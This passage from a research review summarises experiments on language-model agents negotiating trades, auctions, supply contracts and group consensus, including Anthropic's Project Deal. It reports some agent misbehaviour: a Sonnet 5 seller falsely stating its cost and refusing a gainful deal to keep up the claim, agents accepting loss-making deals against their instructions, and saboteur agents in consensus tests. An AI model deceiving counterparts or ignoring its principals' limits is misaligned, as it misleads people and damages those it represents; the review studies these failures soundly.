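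They also ran a bargaining game and an auction. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. With coarse information, they know only whether some price would benefit both, while with full information they also know what the item is worth to each of them. The score measures how evenly they split the gain. An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. With coarse information, they know how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost.

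The table shows how the final outcomes changed for four of the models when the researchers replaced coarse information with full information.

| Model | Trade (share of highest possible total) | Bargaining (evenness, six messages) | Auction (share of highest possible total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
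| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

GPT-6 Sol traded almost perfectly when it knew only which good the other side preferred. When it knew the other side's exact values, it made more counteroffers that raised its own gain and lowered the total gain. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to do this, these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the highest possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Sonnet 5 had more room to improve, and it made better proposals when it knew the exact values. On average, both of its agents gained, whichever had the better opportunity to capture value.

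This difference matters if the agents can veto the disclosure rule itself. Two Sonnet 5 agents would both have reason to accept full disclosure, but a GPT-6 Sol agent that expected to be on the losing side would refuse it.

The totals treat a unit of gain for Ann as equal to a unit for Bob. Nash's rule, which picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, doesn't make that assumption. Among simple swaps, it would pick two X for three Y, which gives Ann 75 and Bob 175. It ranks even the one-for-three swap above the equal one (9,600 against 8,100). A fall in the total can therefore reflect a different division of the gains that isn't clearly a worse agreement.

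Exact values become more useful when good trades are harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, full information raised the total for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. For GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, the total rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Longer conversations can partly make up for missing information. In a comparison that used just six markets, extending talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 when they started with full information.

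Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the total. It proposed a swap that each agent accepted or rejected in private, much as in Yang and Nyarko's experiment with people. With all four models tested, the mediator did best when it had exact values, and came close to the highest possible total. Agents negotiating directly did best with coarse information. When information was limited, they did better than the mediator because they could learn by talking.

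This result is promising for agents with vetoes, since both negotiators had to accept the proposal. But the mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping exact values away from them. The mediator received the true values, which real agents would have a reason to misreport.

### The last offer

In the six-message bargaining game, the agent that opens also makes the last offer, in message five. The other agent can only accept or reject it. Delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, so an opener that expects the other agent to accept any gain can wait until then and claim nearly everything.

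With full information, Grok 4.7 came close to this. Its sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. The agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the average evenness of the agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The agents did propose fair prices during these talks, where the most even proposals averaged 0.97. GPT-5.1 often made a tougher demand at the end. With full information, it made a final offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it asked for more than it had before.

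Game theory predicts lopsided deals here if both agents care only about their own gain. The more even splits by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol depart from this prediction. Having a veto doesn't prevent lopsided deals, because an agent that refuses gets nothing. To get a more even split, it would need to be willing to turn down a small gain, and the other agent would need to know that.

The auctions failed instead because buyers and sellers held out for too much of the gain. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller can supply it for 20. If both know this, the buyer might bid 30 and the seller might ask for 70, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 60. With full information, ranking the prices still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but many of those pairs did not trade. Nine of the ten models did worse overall with full information than with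 coarse information.

These agents lost trades even though they had no private information, which is the cause of lost trades in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. As in Nash's demand game, each agent had to guess what the others would demand. The agents could submit a price only once, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can revise their demands.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other. They tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, and full information again lowered auction gains in every one, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. All the main runs used low reasoning effort, and the bargaining averages come from only 30 negotiations per condition, so the exact figures could easily change.

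### Haggling over a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares language models' negotiations to a calculated equilibrium. A seller can make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

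In the equilibrium, the buyer and seller always agree within two rounds. If the buyer opens, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate against copies of themselves. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average. One reason they took this long is that sellers making the first offer proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which was too few for high-demand buyers and too many for low-demand buyers.

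Before counting delay, the agents captured 95.4% of the available profit. After discounting for delay, they kept 66%, compared with 96% in the equilibrium. The discount factors were as low as 0.4 a round, which is severe for software that can complete a round in seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test. The strongest models took even longer, at 3.25 rounds, but captured 98.9% of the profit before discounting.

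The high rate of agreement is weaker evidence about vetoes than it looks, because both agents knew that a contract was worthwhile at either level of demand. In the theory, the hard cases arise when an agent might be better off with no deal, so the other can't tell a bluff from a genuine refusal.

The agents also divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. The split also depended on which models were negotiating. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best OpenAI and Google models. Principals whose agents have equal vetoes could therefore get very different results because they bought their agents from different companies.

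### Accepting losses and refusing gains

A veto protects a principal only if the agent uses it correctly. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. The strongest model from each company always complied when negotiating with a copy of itself. But 19.2% of negotiations between copies of the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons before answering. In most of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

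Sonnet 5, a newer model, made similar mistakes in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game. It tried to accept a loss in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it had either the least information or coarse information, but in none of the 90 in which it had full information. In one case, a buyer that valued the item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55, even though it had concluded in its private explanation that it should refuse. The software running the game blocked all 13 deals. A principal could use the same safeguard, since a short program can check an offer against a fixed limit more reliably than a language model can.

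Agents can also refuse deals that would help them. In another negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, raised its offer to 26, the last offer the rules allowed. The seller rejected it, again giving its cost as the reason, and so gave up a gain of 3.6 to maintain a false claim. We can't tell from one conversation how common this is, but private information makes such failures possible, because the buyer couldn't know that the seller's stated limit was false.

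### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking any deal with the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

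Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. The employees carried out the deals from only one, in which Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In two of the others, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between the models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, although the agents were bargaining over the same real belongings.

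People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

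The employees did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a veto to prevent unfair deals, because a deal can be better than no deal and still much worse than what a better agent would have negotiated.

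Agents in the market also lost unusually little by refusing an offer, because they could look for another buyer or seller, whereas the research, finance and security agents need one another's consent. The employees had agreed to honour whatever their agents arranged, so they couldn't refuse a deal themselves. One of them ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic notes that it wouldn't recommend leaving people out of real deals in this way.

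### Several parties with secret thresholds

An early test with more than two parties used *scoreable games*, a kind of role-play exercise from negotiation courses. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. They had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 different deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept.

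After 24 turns of discussion, the developer made a final proposal. It passed if it met the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the developer and the party providing the money. In the main game, 55 deals could pass and 12 satisfied all six parties. When GPT-4 played every role with the best prompt, the developer's proposal passed in 81% of games and satisfied everyone in 33%. When the researchers raised the minimums until only 17 deals could pass and two could satisfy everyone, the rates fell to 30% and 5%. Making the developer greedy in the main game reduced the rates from 81% and 33% to 27% and 9%.

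The researchers checked the final proposal against the agents' secret minimums instead of having the agents vote on it, so an agent couldn't reject an acceptable deal in the hope of getting a better one. They also told the agents in the main game to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. The 33% figure therefore measures how often the developer found a deal that everyone could accept, which is the task of synthesis. Agents with real vetoes would probably have agreed less often.

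Ali's experiment with three GPT-4.1 representatives did give them vetoes, and under unanimity they passed a plan in only two of 24 runs. A good plan should have been easier to find than in the main scoreable game, because one plan in eight was good for everyone, compared with one deal in 60. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in results to voting alone, but the gap is consistent with agents strategically refusing good plans.

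The developer may also have found some deals without learning much from the discussion. Before any discussion, GPT-4 agents correctly guessed the other parties' preferred options 61% of the time from the project description. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a comparison in which the agents don't communicate. If a developer can do as well without communicating, its success isn't evidence of negotiation. The study also repeated the original games with other models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggled to follow the required format, while larger open-weight models could approach the performance of proprietary ones.

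A small test from August 2026 adds little to these results for groups. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that pairs of agents always reached agreement when they had to follow a fixed sequence of offers and replies. Without that sequence, the two models tested reached agreement about 97% and 93% of the time. Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents try to divide resources, but only 4.2% of attempts succeeded. They treat that test as a failed experiment, so the figure doesn't show what three agents can do.

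Their auction results are more informative. In an auction where no bidder could gain by lying, one model bid its true value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close to its true value. Designers who rely on a rule that rewards honesty would need to check that their agents respond to it.

### Agreement without stakes

Some experiments give the agents no conflicting goals. In the number game that Berdoz and colleagues ran, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those starting numbers. Every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop.

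Without any saboteur, the groups reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of runs. Groups that failed usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number. The rate of valid agreement was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Mentioning that saboteurs might be present, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

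*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, June 2026) showed that an old method from distributed computing can help with this task. Before an agent sees the others' numbers, a filter removes a few of the highest and lowest. The agent then chooses its next number from what remains. The tests used groups with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. With no saboteurs, removing six numbers from each end raised success from 60% to 100%. With two saboteurs, success rose from 30% to 100%. Each condition had only ten trials, and the saboteurs chose extreme numbers, which this filter is designed to remove.

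The filter would be unsuitable for agents with conflicting goals. Suppose three agents are choosing how many hours a week to reserve for research, and the research agent can't accept fewer than 40. If the others propose 10 and 15, a filter that removes extreme proposals would remove the only one the research agent could accept. The group might then converge quickly on a number that the research agent vetoes.

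Neither of these studies measured frontier models. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, groups of GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took an average of two rounds to agree on school mathematics problems and 4.1 on harder competition problems. These models are stronger than those in the number game, but agreement was also easier because each problem had a correct answer. Weaker models could improve by adopting a better argument. On the competition problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3% to about 54% after it saw other agents' answers. An agent that wants a different outcome doesn't have this reason to follow the others.

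Language models can agree more reliably when they have something at stake than they did in the number game. Liang and Xu's strongest models reached a contract every time, even though the buyer and seller wanted different prices. These models negotiated in pairs, and both sides gained from a contract, whereas the agents in the number game had no preference that would make one number stand out.

### Training a model to reach agreement

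In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to resolve conflicts by negotiating with a copy of itself. The two agents received a dilemma and opposing priorities, such as keeping costs low and maximizing quality, and had up to seven turns to find a solution. GPT-4o-mini determined whether the agents had agreed and scored the solution against a set of shared values, including support for other people's ability to act. A failed negotiation scored zero.

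During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared the trained model's final solutions with the untrained model's. Excluding cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers, it chose the trained model's solutions 57% or 63% of the time, depending on how the researchers generated the text. Scores on general tests of reasoning and instruction-following stayed about the same. Training on the same values without negotiation made the model worse at resolving conflicts than it was before training.

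Even before training, this model agreed more often than the Qwen3-14B agents in the number game. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini counted a negotiation as successful once the agents had settled the main plan, whereas the number game required every agent to hold exactly the same value. Another is that only two agents had to agree.

The agents had priorities but no private payoffs or no-deal utilities, so nobody could check whether an agreement left either of them worse off. They shared a reward for the final solution and got nothing if the negotiation failed, even if refusing would have been right for one side. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean the agents compromise too early. A research agent trained this way might accept Plan B, which leaves it at −1, because its training never rewarded it for refusing.
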